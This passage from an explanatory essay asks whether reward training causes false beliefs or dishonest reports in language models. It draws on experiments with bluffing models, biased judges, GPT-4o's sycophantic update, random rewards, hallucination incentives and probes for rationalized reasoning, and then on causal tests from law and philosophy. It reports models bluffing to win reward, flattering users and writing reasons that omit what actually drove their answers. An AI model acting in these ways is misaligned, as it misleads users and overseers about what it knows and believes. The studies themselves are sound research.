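In one condition, an honest attempt initially earned, on average, 95% of the reward for a bluff. Under the lottery, all four runs ended with the model almost always bluffing. Under the checker, honesty fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to 68–85% by the end. The model's lists had improved enough that honest attempts earned more reward than bluffs. Across nine matched pairs of runs in which bluffing earned more at the start, honesty collapsed in every lottery run, while five of the checker runs stayed honest or became honest again.

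A matched comparison measures the effect of a reward after a certain amount of training, and the effect may be quite different after twice as much. For example, someone who stopped the checked runs at their lowest point would have underestimated how much the two rewards differ.

The starting model mattered too. Bottman and Oblomkov used the same reward to train two versions of a model that began almost equally honest, at 94% and 97%. One had first been trained on a reward given only for valid proofs and lists, so its lists were correct 77% of the time instead of 66%. That version ended between 78% and 82% honest in three runs, while the other ended between 20% and 47%. Someone who had measured only how often each version bluffed before this training would have expected the reward to affect them similarly.

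Rewarding a true answer to one question can also encourage a false answer to another. At the start of training, an update that made "derivable" more likely on one puzzle made it more likely on nearly all of them. Even when honest attempts earned slightly more reward than bluffs, the model bluffed more for a while, because it was also learning to say "derivable" on puzzles where that was correct.

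Pushing the reward the other way produced the opposite error. In a version of the task about computer programs, the model could either call a program correct, or call it buggy and give an input that makes it fail. When an honest attempt to find a bug earned about twice as much reward as a bluff, two models called correct programs correct 79% and 78% of the time after training. When it earned three times as much, they did so 45% and 52% of the time. Similarly, in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025), models rewarded for opposite preferences came to justify opposite choices in their reasoning.

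Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether the bluffing models still represented the truth. They trained a probe on the starting model's activations and applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Given one puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time. They conclude that these models had stopped reporting the truth but still represented it.

The probe's other result is harder to interpret. In the collapsed models, 55–98% of the underivable puzzles had moved past the cutoff, fixed before training, above which the probe counted a puzzle as derivable. This could mean that the models' beliefs changed, since Sturgeon and colleagues took similar movement along a truth direction as evidence that beliefs had shifted. It could also mean that the probe responds partly to the answer the training calls for, a weakness that von Klinski and colleagues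 found in other probes. The preserved ranking shows that the information survived training, but a model can contain information it no longer uses. Better evidence would come from another task in which the collapsed model has to act on whether the goal follows and gets no reward for bluffing.

### Biased judges and false labels

In 2023, researchers deliberately created a reward that was wrong about one subject and right about everything else. They trained a small language model to judge answers to questions about short passages, reversing every label for questions about fruit. They then fine-tuned other models on this judge's verdicts, some by reward and some by imitating the answers it approved.

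Models trained on a mixture of subjects gave false answers mainly about fruit, which matched the bias, and larger models confined their errors more closely to fruit. Models trained only on fruit questions also gave false answers about other subjects.

The researchers argued that the models often did not believe what they said, because their answers changed with the passage. A version of GPT-3.5 said that apples are known for high potassium when the passage described them as low in potassium, and that they are not a good source when the passage described them as high in it. The model had to use the passage's content to contradict it both times. The argument is also supported by a second result, in which two correct examples unrelated to fruit raised the truthfulness of a Llama 2 model trained only on fruit questions from 15% to 48%. The model could therefore still give many of the right answers.

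This evidence is limited because the changing answers were individual examples, not a measured rate. Some models also repeated the same falsehood whatever the passage said, so their answers didn't show what they believed. For these models, the researchers looked at choices instead. One that insisted bananas are green recommended painting an apple with a child who loved yellow, as if it believed its own claim, but it also recommended a banana to an artist who wanted a splash of yellow. The comparison between models was imperfect too. The researchers varied the bias by changing the share of fruit questions, so the models trained without bias had seen no fruit questions. Training those models on the same fruit questions with an accurate judge would have made the comparison closer.

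A later experiment shows how much such a control can matter. Researchers wanted to know whether training a model on its own false conclusions would make it dishonest about other things. They asked Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B to infer bloggers' gender from their posts, and it reasoned its way to the wrong answer 29% of the time. They trained one copy of the model on transcripts that ended in the right answer and another on transcripts that ended in the wrong one. They trained a second pair of copies only on transcripts with right answers, but for one copy they reversed the final answer and left the reasoning unchanged.

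The researchers then asked the models 90 questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. All four copies repeated the government's framing about 14 points less than the starting model did, whether their labels were true or false. The change therefore came from the additional training and not from the falsehoods. Without the copies trained on true labels, the researchers might have concluded that learning falsehoods makes a model more candid about politics. The result held for a second model, Gemma 3 27B, and seemed to hold when the researchers trained by reward or on pairs of answers.

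Training on a selected set of persuasive arguments for the wrong gender did have an effect of its own. It made the model repeat the government's framing more often, but it did not increase lying on the MASK benchmark. A probe could recover the right gender from the activations 74% of the time in this set, so the result is weak evidence that falsehoods a model "knows" to be false spread further than ordinary mistakes. The experiment measured effects on distant subjects, so it provides little evidence about what the copies came to believe about the bloggers.

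### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI accidentally ran a comparison of this kind when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users found the new version strikingly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

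The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this a likely contributor, because users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. One clear strength of the episode as evidence about training is that the same public used two closely related versions within days of each other, so the difference in behaviour came from something in the update.

It is much harder to say which part of the update caused the behavior. Besides changing the reward, the update changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but that together they may have caused the problem. Restoring the old version removed all three at once. To separate their effects, a developer would have to train and test eight versions, one for every combination of the changes.

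The new reward, based on users' thumbs ratings, rewarded answers that users liked. OpenAI believes that the changes together also weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Replacing the ratings with a neutral score of equal weight would remove the reward for agreeable answers but leave the main reward just as diluted. Removing the ratings entirely would undo both effects. Using these two alternatives as baselines could therefore lead to different conclusions about what the ratings caused.

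OpenAI's checks before launch also didn't include a test for sycophancy. It first gave the update to a small number of users, but it mainly recorded whether they liked it, and they seemed to. So there is no published measurement of how much more sycophantic the new version was.

OpenAI also did not report what the model believed, and neither of its statements describes a test of belief. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". This suggests flattery that the model did not take to be true, but it describes how the answers came across. OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly, without retraining. Even complete success would not have shown whether the model believed its answers, since a prompt can change what a model treats as true as well as what it says.

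### What would a neutral reward be?

Random rewards can change a model a great deal, even though they seem neutral because they favour no answer over any other. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

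Researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation is that a technical limit on the size of each update favours habits the model already has. Another is that the model had seen the test in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the test problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that the training switches the model to retrieving memorised answers. A third is that stronger models suffer less from random rewards.

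Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that the starting model matters even when everything else is the same. They compared two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of the main stage of pretraining and one from just after mid-training began. They trained both on identical stored answers with identical random rewards, and repeated this 16 times. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 and the later version 13.7. The problems were synthetic, so memorised test questions cannot fully explain the gains.

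Training with a random reward therefore can't safely be treated as training without pressure. If the medical assistant already tended to sound confident, random scores might strengthen that tendency, and the developer would underestimate the raters' effect.

Giving every answer the same reward avoids this problem but creates another. Common training methods compare each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If all the rewards are equal, training reinforces nothing, so the neutral copy is the same as the starting model. The comparison then measures the effect of the whole reward stage, including everything the raters liked besides confidence.

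A third option is to keep the reward and remove only the unwanted preference. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making it more common. The penalty equals ln(m1 ÷ m0) ÷ β, which is exactly 1 in the worked example, the same amount by which the reward favoured agreement. To apply it, a developer must be able to detect agreement reliably, and Shapira and colleagues point out that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality. Tan and colleagues could easily specify a neutral reward because their models stated confidence as a separate number. In ordinary medical advice, the same wording conveys confidence, clarity, warmth and brevity, so a penalty on one will probably affect the others.

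These studies are also weak at measuring belief. Most recorded agreement, stated confidence or accuracy. Liang and colleagues separately asked their shopping assistant what it believed, but they compared it with the model before preference training, not with a copy trained on a different reward. Bottman and Oblomkov used a probe, but they applied it to facts that were in the prompt.

For a belief like the assistant's view of its own accuracy, the developer would have to run the tests of belief described earlier on both copies. A probe retrained on each copy might work equally well on both and hide a shift between them. A probe kept fixed from before training would detect the shift, but the developer could not tell from it whether the belief had changed or only how the model encodes it.

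## Would better evidence have corrected the belief?

The remaining baselines keep the same reward but improve the data. In the running example, if the assistant had learned from a record of its own medical answers, its estimate would have fallen from 95% to 82%, close to the true figure of 80%. This comparison seems to offer a simple test, since we would expect better evidence to correct an error caused by ignorance but not a motivated distortion.

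Stated exactly, the test asks what share of the error the extra data would remove if the reward stayed the same:

share corrected = (B(D, r) − B(D⁺, r)) ÷ (B(D, r) − true figure)

For the assistant, this is (95 − 82) ÷ (95 − 80), or about 87%. Pure ignorance should score close to 100%, and pure distortion close to zero.

A high score does not rule out distortion. Neutral raters would have lowered the assistant's estimate by five points, a third of its error, yet the record removes almost all of the error. A list of wrong diagnoses counts against the 95% figure whether the figure came from raters or from sales brochures. Evidence also limits motivated beliefs in people. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Evidence that leaves no such justification for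 a belief should therefore correct it, however strong the motive.

A low score is just as ambiguous. The assistant might be unable to use the record, in which case its error would be ignorance as defined here. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested stayed overconfident even after seeing their earlier results, but no evidence links this to reward. A model may also resist evidence because it was already very sure, or because it distrusts the source.

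The timing of the evidence also matters. Showing a record to a trained model takes far less compute than retraining it with that record, but tests a different counterfactual. A belief that persists when the model sees the record in its prompt might never have formed if the record had been in the training data.

### Two assistants and one record

Suppose an assistant considers only two possibilities, that it is right 95% of the time or 80% of the time, and thinks the first is four times as likely. Then it sees 20 of its past answers, of which 16 were right. An assistant that is right 80% of the time has about a 22% chance of getting exactly this result, and one that is right 95% of the time has about a 1.3% chance. The record therefore favours the 80% figure by roughly 16 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities, multiplies the starting odds of 4 to 1 by 1/16, which gives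 odds of about 1 to 4 for the 95% figure.

To describe distortion, Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, adds a term for motive. In odds, the rule becomes

odds after = odds before × weight of the evidence × M^φ

Here M is how much more attractive one conclusion is than the other, and φ is how susceptible the agent is to motive. If φ is zero, the last term equals 1 and the equation reduces to Bayes' rule. For a trained model, "attractive" has to mean that training favoured the conclusion.

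Two assistants could both start at 4 to 1 for the higher figure, see the same record and end at even odds for different reasons. One is undistorted but suspects that the record may belong to another system, so it counts the record as favouring the lower figure by only 4 to 1. The other trusts the record completely, but its training multiplies the odds of the higher figure by four. An observer who knew only their starting odds, the record and their final odds could not tell which one was distorted. A third assistant that was undistorted and trusted the record completely would also end at even odds if it had started out much surer of the higher figure.

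| Assistant | Odds before | Weight of the record | Push from training | Odds after | Probability of the 95% figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, trusts the record | 4 to 1 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Undistorted, distrusts the record | 4 to 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Undistorted, very sure at the start | 16 to 1 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Distorted, trusts the record | 4 to 1 | 1/16 | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

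More evidence helps only a little. After a second record of the same strength, the odds would drop to 1 to 16 for the assistant that started out very sure, and only to 1 to 4 for the distrustful one. The distorted assistant would still behave exactly like one of these two undistorted assistants. It would match the distrustful one if the push applied to every new record, and the very sure one if the push applied to the claim only once.

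Researchers who study people have run into both problems. The political scientist Andrew Little has argued that directional motives and different priors can explain the same observations. James Druckman and Mary McGrath reviewed research on climate beliefs in 2019 and concluded that the evidence for motivated reasoning fits equally well with people wanting to be accurate but disagreeing about which sources are credible. In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out that party loyalty is correlated with prior beliefs, so an experiment that varies whether news suits someone's party also tends to vary whether it fits what they already thought.

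### News about one's own median

Distrusting unwelcome news can be rational. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a number is above 50, and a source that is equally likely to be always right or always wrong says it is below 50. By Bayes' rule, she should think there is only a 10% chance that the source is always right, because she was 90% sure that its message was false. If her party also wanted the number to be high, her distrust would look like motivated reasoning.

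Thaler removes this confound by giving each person a message about a number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. About 1,000 Americans, recruited online in 2018, answered factual questions with numerical answers, such as the US murder rate in the last year of Obama's presidency. For each question they gave this number, their median, and could earn more by stating it accurately. They then read a message claiming either that the true answer was greater than their median or that it was less. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants were not told which, and estimated the probability that it was True News.

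If someone thinks the true answer is equally likely to be above or below her estimate, a message saying which it is tells her nothing about whether the source is reliable, so she should trust either message equally. This holds even if she has a strong prior, because the message refers to her own median, which already reflects that prior. It also holds if she tends to underreact to evidence, since the message contains no evidence about the source. General gullibility raises her trust in both messages, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. Participants did lean toward gullibility, on average giving political news a 57% chance of coming from a truthful source.

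Earlier experiments mostly gave people informative news and compared their reactions to good and bad news. Of the eight that Thaler lists, three found a stronger reaction to good news and five did not. People in such experiments revise their beliefs too little in general, which makes a smaller effect of motive hard to detect.

With the new design, participants thought news on nine politically charged topics was 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it suited their party than when it didn't, with a standard error of 0.6 points. Eight of the nine topics showed the effect individually. Ratings of news on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. On the political questions, participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News. Fake News always pointed away from the right answer, in the direction of the participant's existing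 error, which was often the direction their party preferred. A replication a year later confirmed the main results.

Half of the participants also gave a second guess at the answer, and they followed party-friendly messages more readily than unfriendly ones. This suggests that participants weren't rating party-friendly news highly just to make a political statement. It is harder to rule out that people may guess hastily at first and move towards their party's view when the second screen makes them think again. Thaler found no sign that they thought longer about welcome news, on which they spent 14.6 seconds, compared with 14.8 on unwelcome news.

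A developer could adapt the design to a language model. The assistant would give an accuracy figure that it considers equally likely to be too high or too low (its median), and then judge how far to trust a message saying that the true figure is higher or lower. Yao and colleagues found that even base models defer to claims in the prompt, but that tendency would raise trust in both messages and largely cancel out when they are compared. The difficulty is getting the assistant to report its real median. If reward has taught it to state 95% when its real median is 80%, it will expect the true figure to be lower than the one it gave. That expectation would increase its trust in the "lower" message and could hide a distortion towards "higher".

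Even a clear result would show only how the assistant reads new evidence, not how it acquired its belief. Reward could have produced the 95% figure and still left the assistant able to weigh later evidence fairly. The assistant would then show no bias on Thaler's test, but its belief would still be a motivated distortion. To connect biased reading with reward, the developer would have to run the test on copies trained with different rewards.

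### Guessing when the facts are missing

Ignorance and pressure can also combine to produce a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Ignorance explains why the model couldn't give the right date, but it doesn't explain why the model gave a date instead of saying it didn't know.

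"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the guessing to right-or-wrong grading, where a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Any chance of being right, even 1 in 365 for a random birthday, therefore gives guessing a higher average score than "I don't know". The paper proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for guessing is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

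Their argument is about benchmarks, which affect training indirectly by influencing which models developers build and release. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same incentive in training itself. When developers use GRPO, a reward-based training method, on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, any response without the correct number earns zero, so the model gains nothing by declining to answer.

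The model reports a date, but it may have no belief about the birthday. The MASK benchmark would record none, since the three answers conflict. But the model may also have a belief about whether it knows the birthday. If it represents its chance of being right as tiny and names a date anyway, its belief is accurate and its report is misleading. If it has come to treat its guesses as knowledge, it is wrong about itself in the same way as the medical assistant. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart showing that, before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its multiple-choice answers matched how often those answers were correct. They matched less well afterwards. These are output probabilities, so the reward may have changed the model's confidence or only the way its answers express it.

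The evidence test is misleading for such errors. Repeating the birthday often enough in the training text would remove the false date completely, giving a score of 100%, which suggests that ignorance alone caused the error. But the model would still guess at other people's birthdays. Changing the reward can reduce guessing without teaching the model any dates. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The false date therefore depended on both the missing fact and the grading, and correcting either could have prevented it.

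Telling a finished model about the penalty may do much less. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, put scoring rules with a stated threshold in the prompts of 12 small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more often, but the rate fell by 0.8 points. Moon also told models the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to give that answer. They still made almost no use of the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the rule) to 1 (following it).

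Larger models seem to respond more to the confidence threshold set for answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and according to Moon, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored better by never answering. A model that keeps answering when the penalty for mistakes is high may therefore not be adjusting for the penalty, so the fact that it still answers is weak evidence that it is confident.

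### Reasons written after the answer

The reasoning that many models write before they answer might show whether evidence produced the answer, though a model can also settle on an answer first and then produce reasons for it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for signs of this in the activations of three small models: Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B (*Catching rationalization in the act*).

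They took multiple-choice questions from four collections and asked each one first without a hint and then with a hint pointing to each option in turn. A hint could be an expert's suggestion, an answer inserted as if the model had already given it, or a formatting tag that labelled one option as correct. They called a response motivated if the hint made the model switch to the hinted option, aligned if the model chose that option both with and without the hint, and resistant if the model kept a different answer. For the expert and tag hints, they discarded responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint.

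They then trained probes to recognise motivated responses. Just before the model wrote its first word of reasoning, the probes separated them from other responses with scores between 0.65 and 0.82 across models, question sets and types of hint, where 0.5 is chance. The activations therefore already contained some information about whether the hint would change the answer, though far from enough to classify every case.

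The researchers also compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a separate model that read the complete reasoning and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. The early probes distinguished motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5-nano did. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

Another probe was used to identify which option the hint had pointed to. On one question set with the expert hint, the probe's accuracy for Qwen was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and returned to 95% near the end. The hint seems to become relevant again as the model approaches its answer, even when the written reasoning never mentions it.

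In this study, "motivated" means only that the hint changed the answer. An unsure model that learns an expert favours B has a good reason to switch to B. The models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and followed them much more often on common-sense questions. We would expect the same of an unbiased reasoner whose own evidence was weaker on the common-sense questions. The probes can therefore detect an influence that the written reasons omit, but not whether the model gave the hint more weight than it deserved.

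The influence that Mirtaheri and Belkin studied also came from the prompt, not from training. They compared prompts with and without a hint. To look for the effect of reward, a researcher could instead label responses by comparing copies of a model trained with different rewards. A probe trained on those labels might recognise answers that depended on the reward, but making the labels would require the retraining that the probe was meant to avoid.

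### What each explanation predicts

The table applies each explanation in its pure form to the medical assistant. A dagger marks cells in the same row that predict the same observable result.

| What changes | Ignorance error | Motivated distortion | Sycophantic reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener: a user who prefers modest answers | Still says 95% † | Still says 95% † | Says something closer to 80% |
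| Evidence: the assistant sees its own record | Lowers its figure, unless it was very sure or distrusts the record † | Lowers its figure, unless training also distorts how it reads the record † | Still says 95%, since its belief was already correct |
| Reward: retraining with raters who are neutral about confidence | Still says 95% | Says a lower figure † | Says a lower figure † |
| Stakes: wrong diagnoses become more costly | Refers cases to a doctor as if it were right 95% of the time † | Refers cases to a doctor as if it were right 95% of the time † | Refers cases to a doctor as if it were right 80% of the time |

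The stakes row depends on the assistant taking costs into account, which Moon's models barely did. A developer should first check whether the assistant's referrals respond to costs.

Of the four changes, only changing the reward distinguishes ignorance from distortion. If the figure falls after retraining, the cause could be either distortion or sycophantic reporting, so the developer must also vary the listener or the stakes to tell which. Real errors may not fit any of the columns exactly. In the running example, the raters' preference accounts for only part of the error.

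## What if the data and the reward would each have been enough?

The comparisons so far change one part of the training and check whether the belief changes too. They can all fail to find a cause if the belief had two causes and either would have been enough. Suppose we ask only whether the medical assistant overrates itself, not by how much. With neutral raters it would have put its accuracy at 90% instead of 95%, so it would still have overrated itself. Suppose also that raters who prefer confidence would have produced an estimate of about 90% in an assistant whose pretraining text contained no praise of AI. Removing only the raters' preference or only the praise would then leave the error in place.

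These comparisons rely on the but-for test, under which X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. Halpern calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law. Here the test oddly implies that neither the praise nor the preference caused the error, even though the assistant would have judged itself roughly accurately if both had been absent. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that two or more causes were present and each would have been enough for the effect.

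In Halpern's standard example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The medical assistant's case has the same structure, because either the praise or the preference alone would have produced the false belief.

### Repairing the but-for test

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a replacement called the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was enough to produce the effect but would not have been enough without that event. The raters' preference and the praise both pass, because each was enough by itself, and removing it from a set with no other events leaves an empty set, which is not enough.

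Halpern objects that Wright never defined "enough". In one of Wright's own examples, Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison works. Poisoned tea and a person who drinks it seem enough for a death, so Paula would count as having caused Victoria's. It is also unclear whether the set of conditions must include the facts that Victoria was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote. Likewise, the raters' preference produces the error only if training runs long enough and nothing later undoes it.

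Halpern's own version requires the set to guarantee the effect in every background situation, and to still guarantee it when we add any other facts that actually held. One such fact is that Victoria did not die at the moment the poison would have killed her. Once we add it, the poisoned tea no longer guarantees her death, so Paula's poisoning doesn't count as a cause. But it is hard to guarantee an effect in every background situation. If officials might have called off an election because of bad weather, no set of votes guarantees a win in every situation, so the winner's victory has no cause under this version. Halpern therefore suggests a weaker version that considers only a chosen range of situations.

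Halpern and Judea Pearl took a different approach in 2001. Their definition and its later revisions share two conditions. The cause and the effect must both have happened, and the cause must contain nothing superfluous, since otherwise "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" could count as a cause of a fire. The versions differ over which alternative situations we may consider. In the original, we may change the values of other variables before testing whether the effect depends on the candidate cause, provided the effect still occurs when the candidate cause is present. If we set the praise to "absent", the assistant overrates itself only when the raters prefer confidence, so their preference is a cause. The praise is a cause by the same reasoning.

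This freedom makes the original definition count too many things as causes. In a counterexample from 2003, one person loads a gun that a second person never fires, while a third shoots the prisoner dead. The definition makes loading the unused gun a cause of death, because the death would have depended on it if the second person had fired and the third had not. By the same logic, if a developer prepared misleading examples for a training stage and then cancelled the stage, preparing them could count as a cause of a belief that came from somewhere else.

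*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows us to hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. The praise was present, so we can't remove it when we test the preference alone. Changing both together does alter the outcome, so the pair is the cause, and the praise and the preference are each part of it.

| Test | The preference, if either cause was enough | The preference, if both causes were needed |
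|---|---|---|
| But-for | Not a cause | A cause |
| NESS | A cause | A cause |
| Original Halpern-Pearl | A cause | A cause |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Part of a cause | A cause |

Under NESS or the original definition, a critic can say that the reward caused the assistant to overrate itself, but must accept that the praise did too. A developer couldn't tell from either claim that the assistant would still overrate itself if only the raters were replaced. The modified definition makes this clear because it counts the reward as only "part of a cause", which means that something else has to change as well.

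Under the modified definition, what counts as a cause depends on which variables the model includes. Halpern adds variables to the forest fire example that record whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, and the lightning and the match then each count as a cause. If we add only a variable for "the match alone", the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one. Halpern regards this as a strength, because the choice of variables shows what we care about. It is less helpful in a dispute over the medical assistant, where a critic of the raters could add a variable that makes their preference the only cause, and the developer could add one that makes the data the only cause.

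Causes of unequal strength raise a further problem. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Under NESS and the modified definition, Jane did not contribute to his death. But if Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, Jane would count as a contributor. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on what Julie could have done instead.

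This dependence seems less strange for training, because a claim about training needs a baseline anyway. Here the baseline for the data also affects whether the reward counts as part of the cause. Suppose the praise was enough to produce the error and the raters' preference was only half strong enough. If the developer could have filtered out all the praise, the preference is not part of the cause. If the best available filter would have caught half of it, the preference is part of the cause, because it would have made up for the praise that was removed.

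### How probable is it that the reward was necessary?

Training involves chance, so "enough" is usually a matter of probability. If a developer trained many assistants under each of four conditions, the share that ended up overrating themselves might look like the invented percentages below. These percentages are separate from the assistants' estimates of their own accuracy.

| Praise in pretraining text | Raters prefer confidence | Runs that end in the false belief |
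|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 95% |
| Yes | No | 90% |
| No | Yes | 90% |
| No | No | 5% |

In 1999, Pearl defined two quantities that apply here. The probability of necessity is the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred.

Both quantities are about what the same run would have done under other conditions, which the rates don't directly show. Jin Tian and Pearl worked out in 2000 what the rates can establish. Two assumptions give exact answers. The first is no confounding, meaning that runs with and without the cause don't differ in other ways that affect the belief. A developer who sets the conditions can satisfy this, but someone comparing two companies' models usually can't. The second is no reversed effects, meaning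 that the cause never prevents the belief in a run that would otherwise have ended with it. If p₁ is the rate with the cause and p₀ the rate without it, then

probability of necessity = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

probability of sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀)

An example with 100 runs shows why the first formula works. With the praise alone, 90 end in the false belief. If there are no reversed effects, those same 90 and five more end in it when the raters also prefer confidence. So the preference was necessary in five of the 95 runs with both causes and the belief, or about 5%. The figure for the praise is the same. For the two together, it is (95 − 5) ÷ 95, or about 95%.

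We can therefore be almost sure that this assistant needed at least one of the two causes, and almost sure that either one would have been enough on its own. A court that asked whether the raters' preference was more likely than not to have been necessary would answer no, and would say the same about the praise. The but-for test therefore still misses both causes when we add probabilities to it.

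The probability of sufficiency is the chance that introducing the preference would produce the belief in runs where both were absent. In runs with neither cause and no belief, it is (90 − 5) ÷ (100 − 5), or about 89%. In runs where the praise was present but the belief still failed to form, it is (95 − 90) ÷ (100 − 90), or 50%. The preference has less effect in those runs because the praise, itself a strong cause, had already failed to produce the belief. A claim that the reward was "sufficient" should therefore state what else was in the training.

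The assumption of no reversed effects may not hold for language models. A different reward changes the answers that a model learns from, so some runs may avoid the belief by luck. Even without that assumption, the rates limit the probability that the preference was necessary to between about 5% and 11%. The probability can't be higher because only 10 in 100 runs avoid the belief with the praise alone.

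### Three cases that are easy to confuse with it

The four rates measure only how runs end. They would be the same if the praise had already produced the belief before the raters scored any answers, just as Sharon's shot killed Victoria before the poison could. Philosophers use the term pre-emption for cases like this, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced.

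*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates pre-emption with an imaginary bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without checking it. Neither her gender nor her credit was a cause under the but-for test, because she would have been rejected even with better credit, and a man with her credit would have failed the check. But if we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a check and change only her gender, she gets the loan. Urbaniak and colleagues note that probabilities of necessity and sufficiency assign comparable responsibility to her gender and her credit, because they do not account for which route to rejection was active.

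To handle such cases, the causal model needs a variable that shows which cause produced the belief first. In training, a checkpoint saved just before the reward stage can supply it. If the belief was already firm at that point, the reward could have added little. For example, a reward that favors confidence gives the same score to answers that sound equally confident, so it reinforces none of them.

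A reward can also preserve a belief that it did not create. Suppose praise in the pretraining text made the assistant overrate itself. Later example answers that admitted mistakes would have corrected this, but the raters kept rewarding confidence and the belief remained. The reward is then a but-for cause of the belief in the finished assistant, because replacing the raters would have fixed the error.

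This explanation holds only if a correction would otherwise have worked. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee after an assassin has decided not to poison it. Most people would deny that the antidote saved anyone, but under the original definition it did, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Similarly, if nothing in the later training would have lowered the assistant's estimate, the raters did not prevent a correction.

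In the remaining case, neither cause is enough alone. The praise might leave the model slightly inclined to overrate itself, and the reward might turn that inclination into a belief. In Dyrkolbotn's version, Jane and Julie each give Bob half a lethal dose. The but-for test works well here and makes each of them a cause.

| Case | Final result with the praise but neutral raters | Final result with the raters' preference but no praise | Just before the reward stage |
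|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | False belief | False belief | No false belief yet |
| Belief formed earlier | False belief | False belief | False belief |
| Correction prevented | No false belief | No false belief | False belief |
| Neither enough alone | No false belief | No false belief | No false belief yet |

To fill in the last column, the developer only has to test a saved checkpoint. To get the results with neutral raters, the developer can restart training from that checkpoint with a different reward, without repeating pretraining. Together these two columns separate all four cases. For instance, if the reward prevented a correction, the estimate would fall during the new run but stay high during the original one.

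Getting results without the praise is much more expensive, because the developer would have to filter the pretraining text and train again from the beginning. Without that run, the developer can't show that the reward alone would have been enough. An apparent case of overdetermination might be one where the pretraining text caused the false belief and the reward had no effect. Using small models could make the experiment affordable, but two causes that are each enough in a small model may not be in a large one.

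If a checkpoint doesn't yet have the false belief, the data may still have had an influence, because experiments by Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining can leave dispositions that appear only after fine-tuning. The medical assistant's base model may also have had no belief about itself, so a checkpoint taken after training on the example answers but before training with the reward would be more informative.

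When the evidence is unclear, the conclusion depends on the starting assumption. Dyrkolbotn proposes treating a possible cause as pre-empted only when independent evidence supports this. By that standard, a developer who says its raters came too late to matter should produce a checkpoint from before their ratings were used that already contained the belief. Data on how often the final model states the belief would not be enough.

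### Why the blame has no percentages

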